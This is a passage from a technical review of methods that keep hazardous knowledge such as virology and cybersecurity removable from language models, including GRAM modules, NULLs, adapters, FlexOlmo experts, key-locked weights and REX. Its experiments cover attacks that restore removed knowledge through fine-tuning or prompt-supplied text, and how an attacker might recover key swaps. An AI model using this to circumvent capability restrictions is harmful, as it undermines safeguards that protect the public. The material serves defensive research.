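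Roland and colleagues let the general weights learn from 30% of specialist batches in their experiment on stories and from 50% in the one on dual-use subjects. With GRAM, the general weights therefore still learn from some restricted text. The method relies on the module learning most of what is specific to the subject, which leaves little for the general weights to learn.

### The compute ratio

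GRAM's developers measure performance by the compute ratio, which expresses a loss as an amount of training. They train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data, record its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way, and fit the curve

$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha},$$

where $s$ is the number of training steps. Reading the curve in reverse, $L^{-1}(\ell)$ is the number of steps that the baseline needed to reach a loss of $\ell$. The compute ratio of a model with loss $\ell$ is then

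$$\text{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell)}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}, \qquad L^{-1}(\ell) = \left(\frac{A}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha} - s_0.$$

Suppose $A$ is 8, $\alpha$ is 0.1, $s_0$ is 0 and the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. The baseline's final loss is then 3.18. A model with a loss of 3.41 matches the baseline after 5,000 steps, so its compute ratio is 0.5, although its loss is only 7% higher than the baseline's final loss. Because loss falls more slowly as training continues, a large drop in the compute ratio can correspond to a modest drop in prediction quality.

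It is more useful to compare the score after removal with that of a filtered model, which never trained on the subject, than with 0, the score for a perfect removal. Even the filtered model scores far above 0, because most of what it needs to predict a virology paper is ordinary English.

### Children's stories

In the first GRAM experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 26 million parameters on two million synthetic stories covering 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, had their own modules. For comparison, they trained five filtered models, one on the 44 general topics alone and four on those topics plus one of the four topics with modules. They also applied MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly over many tokens when it reads forbidden text.

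To simulate an attack, they retrained each model on 128 sequences from each removed topic. The last column in the table shows the results of the persistence formula, calculated from their unrounded scores with the baseline's score of 1 as the original score.

| Method | General topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after attack | Share of removal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 62% |
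| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 59% |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 11% |

The differences between GRAM and filtering are within the margin of error. MaxEnt removed less to begin with, and the attack restored nearly all of what it had removed. The team also trained DEMix, which scored only 0.25 on general topics. They attribute this to its lack of a shared core, which means each expert has to learn basic English from its own small share of the data.

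Turning off a module also changed what the models wrote. One prompt was about a boy named Samuel who woke to a whirring sound outside his home. With the alien module on, GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields, and the story was just as coherent.

Changing the two probabilities also affected scores on these stories. When the general weights never learned from special topics, the removed topics scored 0.69, but general topics fell to 0.90 and kept topics to 0.88. When the general weights always learned from special topics, general topics rose to 0.97 and kept topics to 1.04, but the removed topics also rose to 0.89, and to 0.97 after an attack. When a random module was never switched on during general text, the core scored 0.98 with all modules off but 0.87 with one on. When one was always switched on,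 the core came to depend on having a module on, and its score with all modules off fell to 0.79.

The model scores 0.69 on the removed topics, well below the 0.78 from filtering. It can't know less about aliens than a model that never read about them, so at least part of the difference must be general damage. A score below filtering's is evidence of better removal only if the general score hasn't dropped.

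The number of modules matters less. With 20 special topics instead of 4, and the same total amount of special text, scores on general and kept topics were still about 0.9. Scores on removed topics rose modestly but stayed between 0.65 and 0.74.

### Virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics

The second experiment used 800-million-parameter models and real text. The general part had 16 billion tokens, mostly educational web pages and code. The four special subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The text for three of the four subjects consisted of scientific papers, so the team also included papers on other subjects in the general part. Otherwise, a module might have seemed to hold knowledge of virology when it had only learned the format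 of a scientific paper.

Averaged over five configurations, GRAM performed about as well as the filtered models on general text, on the subjects it kept and on the ones it removed. It needed one training run instead of the five that filtering took, and used the same total computation as the baseline. Its four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and the virology score held steady when all four were on. Adapters trained on top of a filtered model also matched filtering, but worked less well in combination.

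The team attacked each model by retraining it on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, repeated up to 200 times, and kept the best result. GRAM and filtering held up about equally well, while retraining undid most of MaxEnt's removal. This repeats on real subjects what Deeb and Roger found with isolated facts. But half a million tokens is little more than 1% of the virology text in the baseline's training data, and nobody has published an attack on GRAM as large as the one on SGTM.

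GRAM sampled specialist text at three to four times its share of the data, and used less general text to keep the total computation the same. The researchers attribute GRAM's good scores on retained subjects partly to learning from all four domains at once, but repeating the specialist text probably helped too.

Collateral loss is the least certain part of the result. The general score is an average over text that is 83% web pages, so it could hide damage to the model's knowledge of immunology or harmless cell biology. SGTM's Wikipedia test is more informative here because it measures neighbouring subjects separately.

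A module can also be partly on. As the team raised the multiplier on the virology module's output from 0 to 1, the virology score climbed steadily to about 0.98 and the general score stayed near 1. A company could use this to give a customer partial access to a module's knowledge.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, increasing the amount of text with the number of parameters and keeping text on special subjects at 1% of the amount of general text. For filtering, they trained only one model per size, on general text and virology. GRAM performed about as well as the filtered model at every size, and both fell further behind the baseline on the removed subjects as the models grew. They suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which transfers to any subject, while large ones also learn details found only in the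 subject's own text.

Larger models also resisted attack better, and Anthropic describes bypassing their protection as relatively harder and more expensive. The test's design accounts for some of this, because the attacker always had half a million tokens. That is over a fifth of what the smallest baseline was trained on for each subject, but only 0.2% of what the largest was trained on. An attacker trying to restore a larger model's knowledge would presumably use more text.

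The results for the two largest sizes come from single runs. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on retained virology jumps above the trend. The team trace this to a change in how they added up gradients within each training step. The change strengthened the modules' learning, but the team kept the extra repetition of specialist text that had compensated for the old method. In a check at 200 million parameters, the same change raised the score with virology retained from 0.75 to 1.11, while the score with it removed barely moved, from 0.70 to 0.69. The jump therefore affects the evidence on how well GRAM keeps a subject, but casts little doubt on how well it removes one.

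### When half the labels are missing

Unlike EMO, GRAM needs labels, but it may not need one for every text. To test this, Roland's team trained 400-million-parameter models with half of all the labels removed. On unlabelled text, GRAM switched on every module and updated all the weights. Filtering had to treat unlabelled text as general, so half of the restricted text stayed in the training data.

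With all modules off, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Its general score was 0.96, against 0.99 for filtering, so a general loss of ability explains little of the gap. The gap is the best evidence that absorption works on real subjects, and the strongest reason other than cost to prefer GRAM to filtering.

Roland and colleagues conclude that the modules unrelated to a text learned far less from it than the relevant module did. However, they scored the model only with all four modules off. Those scores show that restricted knowledge collected somewhere in the modules, but not whether unlabelled virology went to the virology module or spread across all four. The distinction wouldn't matter to a company that publishes the model without any modules, but a company that gives a customer the cybersecurity module would need to know that it contains no virology.

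The team also had to resize the network for this test, making each module only 1.25% as wide as the baseline's feed-forward network. They chose the missing labels without regard to content, but real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous passage in an otherwise harmless document. They list such errors among the open questions.

### NULLs, a mask for every source

Giving each subject its own module works for four or twenty subjects, but not for the millions of documents that someone might ask a company to remove. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) designed the models in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (NULLs) for that case. Each layer has a backbone of 500 feed-forward neurons that every text uses, and a pool of 8,000 more, called sinks. Each source uses 100 sinks, which a random-number generator seeded with the source's name picks. The team trained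 a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, each with its own set of sinks.

Two articles share only 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks per layer on average, and each sink is active for about 75,000 articles. The backbone can also learn a fact that appears in a single article, but that article's sinks learn it first because all 6 million articles keep changing the backbone, while far fewer change those sinks. The backbone then has little error left to learn from, as in absorption. Facts that many articles repeat end up in the backbone.

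To make the model forget an article, the team ran it with the sinks of the most similar other article. They then measured the probability of the right answer relative to plausible wrong ones. This ratio fell close to zero for most facts found only in the forgotten article, but was largely unchanged for facts that other articles also contain. A model retrained without the article gave similar results. Two unlearning methods damaged related facts about as fast as the targeted ones.

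In a second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source among 5,000 clusters of web text. With the books' sinks turned off, the model relearned the books no faster than a model never trained on them, whereas ten steps of fine-tuning reversed the effect of an ordinary unlearning method. The model averaged 56.0% over four benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for a standard model, so its general ability didn't suffer.

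NULLs suit copyright and privacy requests better than hazardous knowledge. Dangerous virology appears in many papers, and the method is designed to keep knowledge that several sources share. To make that knowledge removable, a developer would have to define the whole subject as one source before training, as the team did with the books.

Publishing such a model is also harder. The tests switched sinks off but left their weights in place, so anyone who had the weights and knew the method and an article's title could work out which sinks the article uses and switch them back on. The paper suggests zeroing the sinks permanently, but articles share sinks, so zeroing those of 100 randomly chosen articles would wipe out about 72% of the pool. GRAM avoids this problem because its modules are separate, and deleting one leaves the others intact.

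### The limits of matching a filtered model

Roland and colleagues leave open how to instruction-tune a GRAM model, or train it further to follow requests as an assistant. This training could strengthen or blur the separation. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. The company also notes that the experiments measure next-token prediction and don't test practical tasks.

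The improvement with scale is also relative, because a compute ratio compares a model with a baseline of the same size. Suppose a small baseline has a loss of 3.2 on virology and its restricted version has 3.4, while a large baseline has 2.5 and its restricted version has 2.9. The gap is twice as large for the large model, but its restricted version still predicts virology text better than the small baseline does. Roland and colleagues confirm that their larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The danger depends on what a model can do, so a large restricted model may still be unsafe even if the ratio falls with size.

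Some of that remaining ability comes from general text. Cloud and colleagues point out that a model could learn enough from ordinary biology to help with a weapon even if its training data contained nothing about weapons. They hope gradient routing can separate this ability from ordinary biology knowledge more finely than filtering can, but accept that removing one capability may unavoidably harm another that depends on the same knowledge.

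GRAM and SGTM are designed to match a filtered model, so filtering sets the upper limit on how well they can work. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on the largest scale, with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Their stronger filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list of hazardous-biology keywords, about 8% of the pretraining text, and they saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored answers without showing the options, and by that measure the filtered models were at chance. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, far better than models with safeguards added after training.

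But the filtered models could use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. They did well on 1,000 questions the team wrote from the abstracts of biology papers when each question came with the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, a later training stage that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, prevented this, but only until the team also fine-tuned the model. No defence they tested withstood both attacks together. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be equally vulnerable to information supplied in the prompt.

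This weakness can be useful to a company that runs the model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. They also note that anyone who can look up the dangerous text for the model could also read it themselves. That is less reassuring when the model can combine many papers into a plan the reader couldn't have worked out alone.

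A reader of the forum version of the GRAM post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues asked whether the method would still be useful once models can keep learning or work out the missing knowledge. The reply was that the same question applies to filtering, and that both methods would still help. A model that must first read millions of tokens of virology needs much more computation, and the company can monitor what users give it and step in before it produces dangerous instructions. The company can't monitor a model that people download and run themselves.

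## Adding a capability through adapters and separately trained experts

A GRAM model learns the restricted knowledge during pretraining, and the developer deletes that knowledge afterwards. A developer can instead pretrain a model without the capability, then put the capability in an attachment that only approved users receive.

The most common attachment is a LoRA adapter. The developer freezes a weight matrix $W$ of the finished model and trains an addition to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

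$$W' = W + BA.$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, so the adapter has 131,072 weights, about 0.8% as many. $A$ reduces the layer's input to 16 numbers, and $B$ turns those into a correction to the layer's output. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, so removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

### Adapters on a filtered model

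Roland and colleagues compared this strategy with GRAM. They trained a base model on general text alone, froze it, and trained one adapter for each of their four subjects on an even mix of general and specialist text. Each adapter had as many weights as a GRAM module. In the 800-million-parameter model, this meant about 49 million weights per adapter, or rank 128. The total training computation also matched GRAM's.

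With the adapters off, the model was about as weak on the removed subjects as a filtered model and resisted malicious fine-tuning about as well, as expected, since its base is a filtered model. The more informative result is that, with an adapter on, the model predicted the adapter's subject at least as well as a model that had seen the subject throughout pretraining, even though the knowledge was added late. The adapters performed about as well as filtering at every model size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

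Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions suited adapters. Each subject had only about 40 million tokens, fewer than the number of weights in its adapter. They warn that adapters may fall behind when there is much more to learn.

Adapters did less well on the children's stories, where the special topics made up a larger share of the text. Their general score was 0.84, compared with 0.96 for filtering. The total training budget was fixed, so training the adapters left less for the base model, which probably explains part of the gap. On the removed topics, adapters scored 0.69 and filtering scored 0.78, but the adapters' lower general performance accounts for at least part of that difference.

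The type of attachment seems to matter little. In models with 100 million parameters, the team tried LoRA adapters and small feed-forward modules, training each type either alongside the base model or after it. The results depended on when the attachments were trained and hardly at all on their type.

### Several attachments at once

A company with four restricted subjects would like to offer any combination of them. Roland and colleagues report that performance fell in every category when they switched on all four LoRA adapters together, while GRAM's virology score stayed the same as with the virology module alone.

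Adapters trained apart can interfere because the layer simply adds up their corrections:

$$y = Wx + B_1A_1x + B_2A_2x + \dots$$

On virology text, the cybersecurity adapter still adds $B_2A_2x$, and nothing in its training made that term harmless there. Two adapters can also duplicate a correction. Suppose the base scores a word common in scientific papers 2 points too low. The virology and nuclear physics adapters each learn to add 2, so together they make the score 2 points too high, and later layers work from the wrong values.

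*SEQR* (2025), a paper on choosing among adapters, describes the same interference in systems that apply every adapter a user is allowed to have. It proposes selecting, for each input, the adapter that responds most strongly. A developer could instead train a separate adapter for each combination of subjects, but this would require 15 adapters for four subjects and 1,023 for ten.

It is less clear why GRAM avoids the problem. GRAM was never trained with more than one module on at a time, so practice with combinations can't be the reason, and Roland and colleagues say they have no clear explanation. One possibility is that GRAM's core keeps learning alongside the modules and can adjust to them, whereas the LoRA base is frozen before the first adapter is created.

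### Experts trained apart and joined later

Another way to avoid summing everything is to add full experts and let a router choose between them. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced each feed-forward network with eight experts, one for each source of text, such as court opinions, medical papers or Reddit. They proposed deleting an expert to restrict access to its domain.

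This design leaves traces of the domain behind, because all the domains train the same attention heads. Its advantage over an ordinary model also shrank as the models got larger. In the smallest models, perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) was 18.4 with DEMix and 20.6 without. In the largest, it was 13.8 with or without DEMix, when each document used only its own domain's expert.

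In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made copies of one model, trained each separately on its own domain, and used the copies' feed-forward networks as the experts of a new model. They then averaged the remaining weights and trained the combined model so that it learned to route tokens. These last two steps make it harder to withhold a capability from some users, because averaging puts part of what each copy learned into weights that every user gets, and the joint training can spread it further.

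FlexOlmo leaves out both steps. Ai2's *Introducing FlexOlmo* (2025) presents it as a way for hospitals, government agencies and other data owners to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data, and to withdraw their contribution at any time. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, started from a public model with 7 billion parameters. Each owner builds a small mixture of two experts, both copied from the public model's feed-forward networks. The owner trains one expert on private data and keeps the other expert and the attention heads frozen. Because every owner trains alongside the same frozen expert, the trained experts can work together even though their owners never exchange data.

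Each owner also trains one row of the router, $r_i$, which starts as the average embedding of a sample of the owner's documents. To join the experts, the developer stacks these rows into a full router. During its own training, an expert competes only with the public one, so nobody has compared the news expert's scores with the creative-writing expert's. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative bias $b_i$ and choose expert $i$ over the public expert only when

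$$r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot x.$$

The bias limits each expert to text that clearly belongs to its domain. The finished model had 37 billion parameters and eight experts, four of which were active for each token.

Only the owner's expert and its router row are trained on the owner's data, so deleting both removes all of that data's influence on the model and leaves nothing for later retraining to uncover. None of the ablation or unlearning methods in earlier sections guarantees this. However, the guarantee covers a dataset, while a developer who wants to restrict a model cares about a capability.

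### What opting out removes

Shi and colleagues tested withdrawal by deleting the news expert. The score for writing news articles fell, and scores on unrelated tasks barely changed. But the news expert had added little to begin with. The table compares the scores of the public model before any private data was added, copies of it after further training on one dataset, and the full FlexOlmo model.

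| Test | Public model | Trained on the matching dataset | Trained on the best other dataset | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 57.6 | 80.7 |
| Poetry writing | 47.8 | 67.5 | 51.8 | 62.2 |
| Math | 8.2 | 53.1 | 13.6 | 48.5 |
| Coding | 1.1 | 21.0 | 15.8 | 17.2 |

The public model already scored 76.0 on news writing, although the team had filtered news articles out of its training data, so deleting the news expert is unlikely to push the score far below that. The test also measures style more than knowledge of events, because the model continues an article from its first 32 tokens and another language model grades the writing.

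Coding poses a different problem because data from another field can also teach it. The public model can barely code, so nearly all of a trained copy's coding ability comes from the added data. But a copy trained only on the *math* data scored 15.8 on coding, most of the score achieved with the code data, perhaps because many of the math solutions are written as programs. If a company deleted the code expert and kept the math expert, much of the coding ability might remain. This is a prediction based on the overlap between the datasets, since the team reports a deletion only for news. To restrict a capability, the developer would have to delete every expert whose data teaches it.

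Keeping the data apart also lowers performance. In a smaller version with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 over 24 tasks, compared with 36.9 for the public model. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the same data together reached 51.5, with about twice the training computation. FlexOlmo achieved about three quarters of that model's gain over the public model, so Ai2's description of the two as "very close" is somewhat overstated. With equal computation and half the data, the ordinary model scored 46.3, slightly below FlexOlmo. Running several full-sized experts also takes more computation, and a version with three active experts needed 2.5 times as much per token as a dense model.

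Wang and colleagues, who built EMO, object that fixed domains make such a model less flexible, because a new task may not fit any of them. FlexOlmo's results partly answer this objection by showing that the experts can be useful together outside their own domains. On nine general multiple-choice tests, none of the seven private datasets improved the public model by itself, yet the combined model scored 70.8, compared with 68.7 for the public model. The ordinary model trained on all the data still did better on every group of tests in the four-expert comparison, but it also used more computation, so we can't tell how much of its lead is due to FlexOlmo's fixed domains.

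An owner who withdraws also depends on whoever runs the model to delete the expert. The weights reveal only a little of the data. When Shi and colleagues prompted FlexOlmo with the openings of 10,000 math documents, it reproduced 0.7% of them almost word for word, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen the data.

### The base sets the limit

Deleting an adapter or an added expert removes only the capability it added. Suppose a model scores 70 on hazardous biology with a virology adapter and 65 without it, where chance is 25. Removing the adapter eliminates 5 of the 45 points above chance, a depth of 11%. If the base model scored 27 and the adapter still raised it to 70, the depth would be 96%. The difference comes entirely from what the base model learned in pretraining.

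Missing labels can easily let restricted knowledge into the base model. In the experiment with half the labels removed, the base was trained on unlabelled specialist text as if it were general text, so taking the adapters off removed no more specialist knowledge than imperfect filtering did. Unlike a GRAM module, an adapter can't absorb restricted text that the base was trained on before the adapter existed.

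Most developers have a finished model that was already trained on web text, including virology. Adding an adapter to it can restrict access to private company documents, which the model has never seen, but not to public science. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further, arguing that it is impractical to put privileged knowledge in separate parameters at all because that knowledge is too entangled with general ability. The results on heads and experts largely support this for finished models. The objection is weaker when the developer keeps the knowledge out of the base model from the start, as the adapters on filtered models show, though Roland and colleagues accept that heavily overlapping capabilities may be inseparable by any method.

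### Adapters as permissions

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that a system whose decisions are based only on the content of a request will always refuse some legitimate users and help some harmful ones, because both can ask the same question. He proposes checking users' credentials, such as an affiliation with a laboratory, against the risk category of the model's output. Several recent systems instead tie permission to particular weights.

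*AC-LoRA*, designed for company chatbots, keeps a separate adapter for each restricted set of documents. It picks adapters by how closely their documents match the question and whether the user has permission to see them. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) trains one adapter for each level of access, such as one on full records and another on records with personal details masked. A gate uses key tokens in the request to select exactly one adapter, which avoids the interference caused by summing adapters. Both designs suit private records, because an ordinary base model is often sufficiently free of the private information already.

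*Locket* (2025) instead leaves every capability in the base model, and the company attaches adapters that make the model refuse requests for capabilities the client isn't authorized to use. This works with any existing model, but only while the company controls the server, since anyone with the weights could leave the adapters off.

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* that withholding an adapter from an open release undermines the purpose of publishing the weights, and that distributing adapters securely becomes impractical with many levels of access. They instead publish all the weights and withhold only a key, which lists attention heads and feed-forward neurons to swap between layers. The swaps affect about 5% of the weights. The published model runs normally, and making the swaps unlocks the private capability.

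An existing model would break if someone rearranged it like this, so El Feghali and colleagues pretrain both arrangements together. They update the movable weights only when training the keyed arrangement, which forces the public one to rely on the rest. They then fine-tune the movable weights on private data and penalize any change in the public arrangement's predictions. A model with 180 million parameters learned facts from 400 invented biographies this way. It recalled all of the facts with the key and none without it. Training the public arrangement on half of the biographies recovered nothing about the other half. The model gave almost no correct answers until more than 90% of the key was right.

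The locked model passed the same kind of test that ordinary unlearning failed. But the private knowledge is still in the published file, and the team has no proof that an attacker couldn't find the swaps. Fine-tuning also changes the movable weights in a way that partly reveals which ones they are. An attacker could try different swaps and use the loss as a guide, since it may improve long before the model gives any correct answers.

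Distributing a key instead of an adapter saves a modest amount of data. For a model with 100 billion parameters, El Feghali and colleagues estimate that a key takes up 266 kibibytes and an equivalent adapter 1.9 gibibytes. The adapter is over 7,000 times larger, but only about 1% of the size of the model, which an authorized user has to download anyway. If the base model lacks the capability and the developer withholds the adapter, the published file contains no hidden capability for an attacker to unlock.

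## Moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts after pretraining

In October 2026, Jin and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed REX (Relocating into Removable Experts) for developers whose finished model already has the restricted knowledge, a case where withholding an adapter or pretraining with GRAM or SGTM doesn't help. REX adds new experts to a finished mixture-of-experts model, trains the model further so that it relies on them for hazardous text, and deletes them before release.

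The team applied REX to three models, adding eight experts to every layer. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Intern-S2 originally have 40 layers with 256 experts per layer, Gemma-4-26B-A4B has 30 layers with 128, and all three use 8 experts per token. The team treated biology and cybersecurity separately, giving six settings. The hazardous text came from the collections published with WMDP, and the general text consisted of educational web pages.

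### Copying experts and steering text to them

The added experts start as copies. To decide which experts to copy, the team count how often the router selects each one on hazardous and on general text, and take the difference:

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{harm}} - f_i^{\text{gen}}.$$

The team rank experts by the percentage of hazardous tokens they run for minus the percentage of general tokens, because ranking by hazardous text alone would favour general-purpose experts. An expert that runs for 12% of hazardous tokens and 1% of general ones, a difference of 11 points, is a better candidate than one that runs for 30% and 28%, a difference of 2. In each layer, the team copy the eight experts with the largest differences, together with their router rows, and scale the originals down by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7. At full strength, the originals would compete with their copies for hazardous text,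 but if they were scaled to zero, the model would lose too much general ability.

The team then train on a mixture of both kinds of text, using the gradient masking introduced with SGTM. Both kinds update the routers, but only hazardous text updates the added experts, and only general text updates the original ones. Attention heads and shared experts stay fixed. The team also keep general text from reaching the added experts by setting those experts' router scores to minus infinity before the router picks its top eight. The original experts then handle general text alone, and their hazardous knowledge should fade because no text reinforces it.

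In normal use nothing hides the added experts, so the router has to learn to tell the two kinds of text apart. Two extra losses train it to do so. Let $\bar z$ be the average share of the router's weight that the added experts would receive if nothing hid them. The mass loss adds a penalty when this share is too low on hazardous text or too high on general text:

$$\text{hazardous text: } a\,[z_{\min} - \bar z]_+ \qquad \text{general text: } b\,[\bar z - z_{\max}]_+$$

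Here $[u]_+$ is $u$ if $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the penalties. For Qwen3.5, the floor $z_{\min}$ is 0.75 and the ceiling $z_{\max}$ is 0.02. A batch of hazardous text that gives the added experts 60% of the weight falls 0.15 short of the floor and is penalized, while a batch that gives them 80% is not.

An added expert could still run on general text with a very small weight. The rank loss discourages this by acting on the order of the scores:

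$$L_{\text{rank}} = \text{average over general tokens of } \max\big(0,\ \delta - (s_K - h_{\max})\big).$$

Here $s_K$ is the eighth-highest score among the original experts, $h_{\max}$ is the highest score among the added ones, and $\delta$ is a margin of 0.1. If the eighth original expert scores 1.00 and the best added expert scores 0.95, the added expert wouldn't run, but its score is within the margin, so the penalty is 0.05.

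The training raised the added experts' share of the router's weight on hazardous biology text from 17–27% to 65–76%. On cybersecurity, where the team had far less text, their share rose from 15–22% to 35–47%.

The team then deletes the added experts and their router rows. Some hazardous knowledge remains in the original experts and in the parts of the model that never changed, so they also run a light round of unlearning with RMU, which changes only feed-forward weights in three early layers. The developer keeps the deleted experts, reattaches them whenever the model needs further training, and deletes them again before release. One training run therefore produces a full model for authorized users and a restricted one for the public.

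"Relocating" describes only part of what REX does. In four of the six settings, including biology on Qwen3.5, the team set the learning rate of the added experts to zero, so these experts learned nothing from the hazardous text and training changed only the routers and the original experts. In those settings, REX duplicated existing knowledge, weakened the original experts and sent hazardous text to the copies.

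### How deep the removal is and how much survives

On WMDP's biology questions, the original Qwen3.5 scores 83.2%. The REX model scores 80.8% with the added experts attached and 32.4% without them. Without them, it has lost 50.8 of the original's 58.2 points above chance, a depth of 87%. Jin and colleagues then reattached the experts, fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and deleted the experts again. The model then scored 42.8%, so 80% of the removal survived (40.4 of the 50.8 points). RMU alone lowered the original model's score to 44.1%, a depth of 67%, but the same fine-tuning raised it to 78.3%, so only 13% of that removal survived.

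The table gives WMDP scores for all six settings, with depths and shares kept calculated from them.

| Setting | Original | REX, experts attached | REX, experts deleted | REX after fine-tuning | Depth before fine-tuning | Share kept | RMU alone, before → after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 80.8 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 87% | 80% | 44.1 → 78.3 | 13% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 61.9 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 92% | 53% | 37.4 → 82.0 | 3% |
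| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 71.0 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 84% | 83% | 29.2 → 60.8 | 36% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 46.5 | 28.2 | 27.3 | 90% | 103% | 27.5 → 40.6 | 56% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 52.8 | 26.3 | 29.8 | 96% | 89% | 35.7 → 51.2 | 33% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 38.9 | 29.4 | 34.0 | 83% | 79% | 26.8 → 35.7 | 63% |

The weakest result is biology on Intern-S2. REX removed more there than on Qwen3.5, but fine-tuning raised the score from 29.6% to 55.0%, restoring about half of the original model's margin above chance.

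The team compared REX with nine unlearning methods, several of which ruined the models' general ability. Among the methods that didn't, REX had the lowest score after fine-tuning in every setting. In biology, its score was 20 to 33 points below the next lowest. In cybersecurity on Gemma 4, it was only 1.5 points below PDU, a method that flattens the model's predictions on hazardous text while capping the loss on ordinary text. Both scores have a standard error of about 1 point, so the difference could be due to chance.

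### What deleting the experts contributes

As a control, the team deleted eight randomly chosen original experts per layer from Intern-S2 after the biology training and before the cleanup. The biology score averaged 78.9% over five random draws, compared with 79.4% before any deletion. Deleting the eight added experts instead lowered it to 64.3%, so the score depends more on them than on randomly chosen experts. Both deletions had about the same small effect on MMLU.

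The control doesn't show how much the relocation training achieved. To measure that, the team would have had to delete the copies before training began, or delete from an unmodified model the eight experts it uses most for hazardous text, and they report neither test.

The table gives biology scores for each stage of the method separately. "RMU only" uses exactly the same settings as the cleanup. Compared with the RMU baseline above, it lowers the score slightly more on Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 but leaves it much higher on Gemma 4 (48.5%, compared with 29.2%).

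| Biology questions in WMDP | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Excision only | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| RMU only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Excision and RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| RMU only, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Excision and RMU, then fine-tuning without the added experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Excision and RMU, then fine-tuning with the added experts, deleted afterwards | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

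Excision alone reaches a depth of 16 to 35%, compared with 56 to 86% for RMU alone, so most of the depth comes from ordinary unlearning. Combining the two lowers the score by a further 4 to 15 points. In cybersecurity on Gemma 4, deleting the added experts before the cleanup lowered the score only from 49.6% to 48.1%. The added experts help mainly after fine-tuning, when far more of the removal remains with REX than with RMU.

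Jin and colleagues argue that the added experts store the hazardous knowledge, because reattaching them to the cleaned Qwen3.5 raises its biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%. But before the cleanup, the model scored 62.9% without them, so it could answer most of the questions using only its other weights. The cleanup scrambled only three of the 40 layers. When the added experts are attached, the router gives them most of its weight on hazardous text, so they probably also help that text bypass the scrambled experts. The 48-point gap would then reflect both the knowledge in the added experts and how well they bypass the scrambled ones.

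An ablation on Intern-S2 raises a similar doubt about the training rules. With gradient masking alone, the excised model scored 68.4% on biology before the cleanup. Adding both the routing losses and the rule that hides the new experts from general text lowered this to 64.3%, and the team credit these additions with moving more knowledge out. But deleting the experts removed 15.8 points with gradient masking alone and 15.1 with the added rules. The excised score fell because the added rules had lowered the whole model's score from about 84% to 79% before deletion. By this measure, they made the model forget some biology without concentrating more of it in the removable experts. The team ran each version only once, and differences of 1 or 2 points are within the error.

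### The cost to neighbouring subjects

Jin and colleagues summarize the effect on Qwen3.5 as a change of less than 3 points in MMLU. That figure compares the model with its experts removed (77.2%) to the same model with them attached (80.1%). Relocation and cleanup had already lowered the score by 2.3 points from the original model's 82.4%, so the total loss is 5.2 points. The corresponding total losses in biology are 4.0 points on Intern-S2 and 5.6 on Gemma 4.

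MMLU's ten biology and health subjects make up only 15% of the questions but account for between 57% and 75% of the lost accuracy. On Qwen3.5, the average for these subjects fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while the average for all others fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. Some of the drop is intended, because the health subjects include virology, but they also include ordinary medicine. Fine-tuning raised the average for the ten subjects only to 72.8%.

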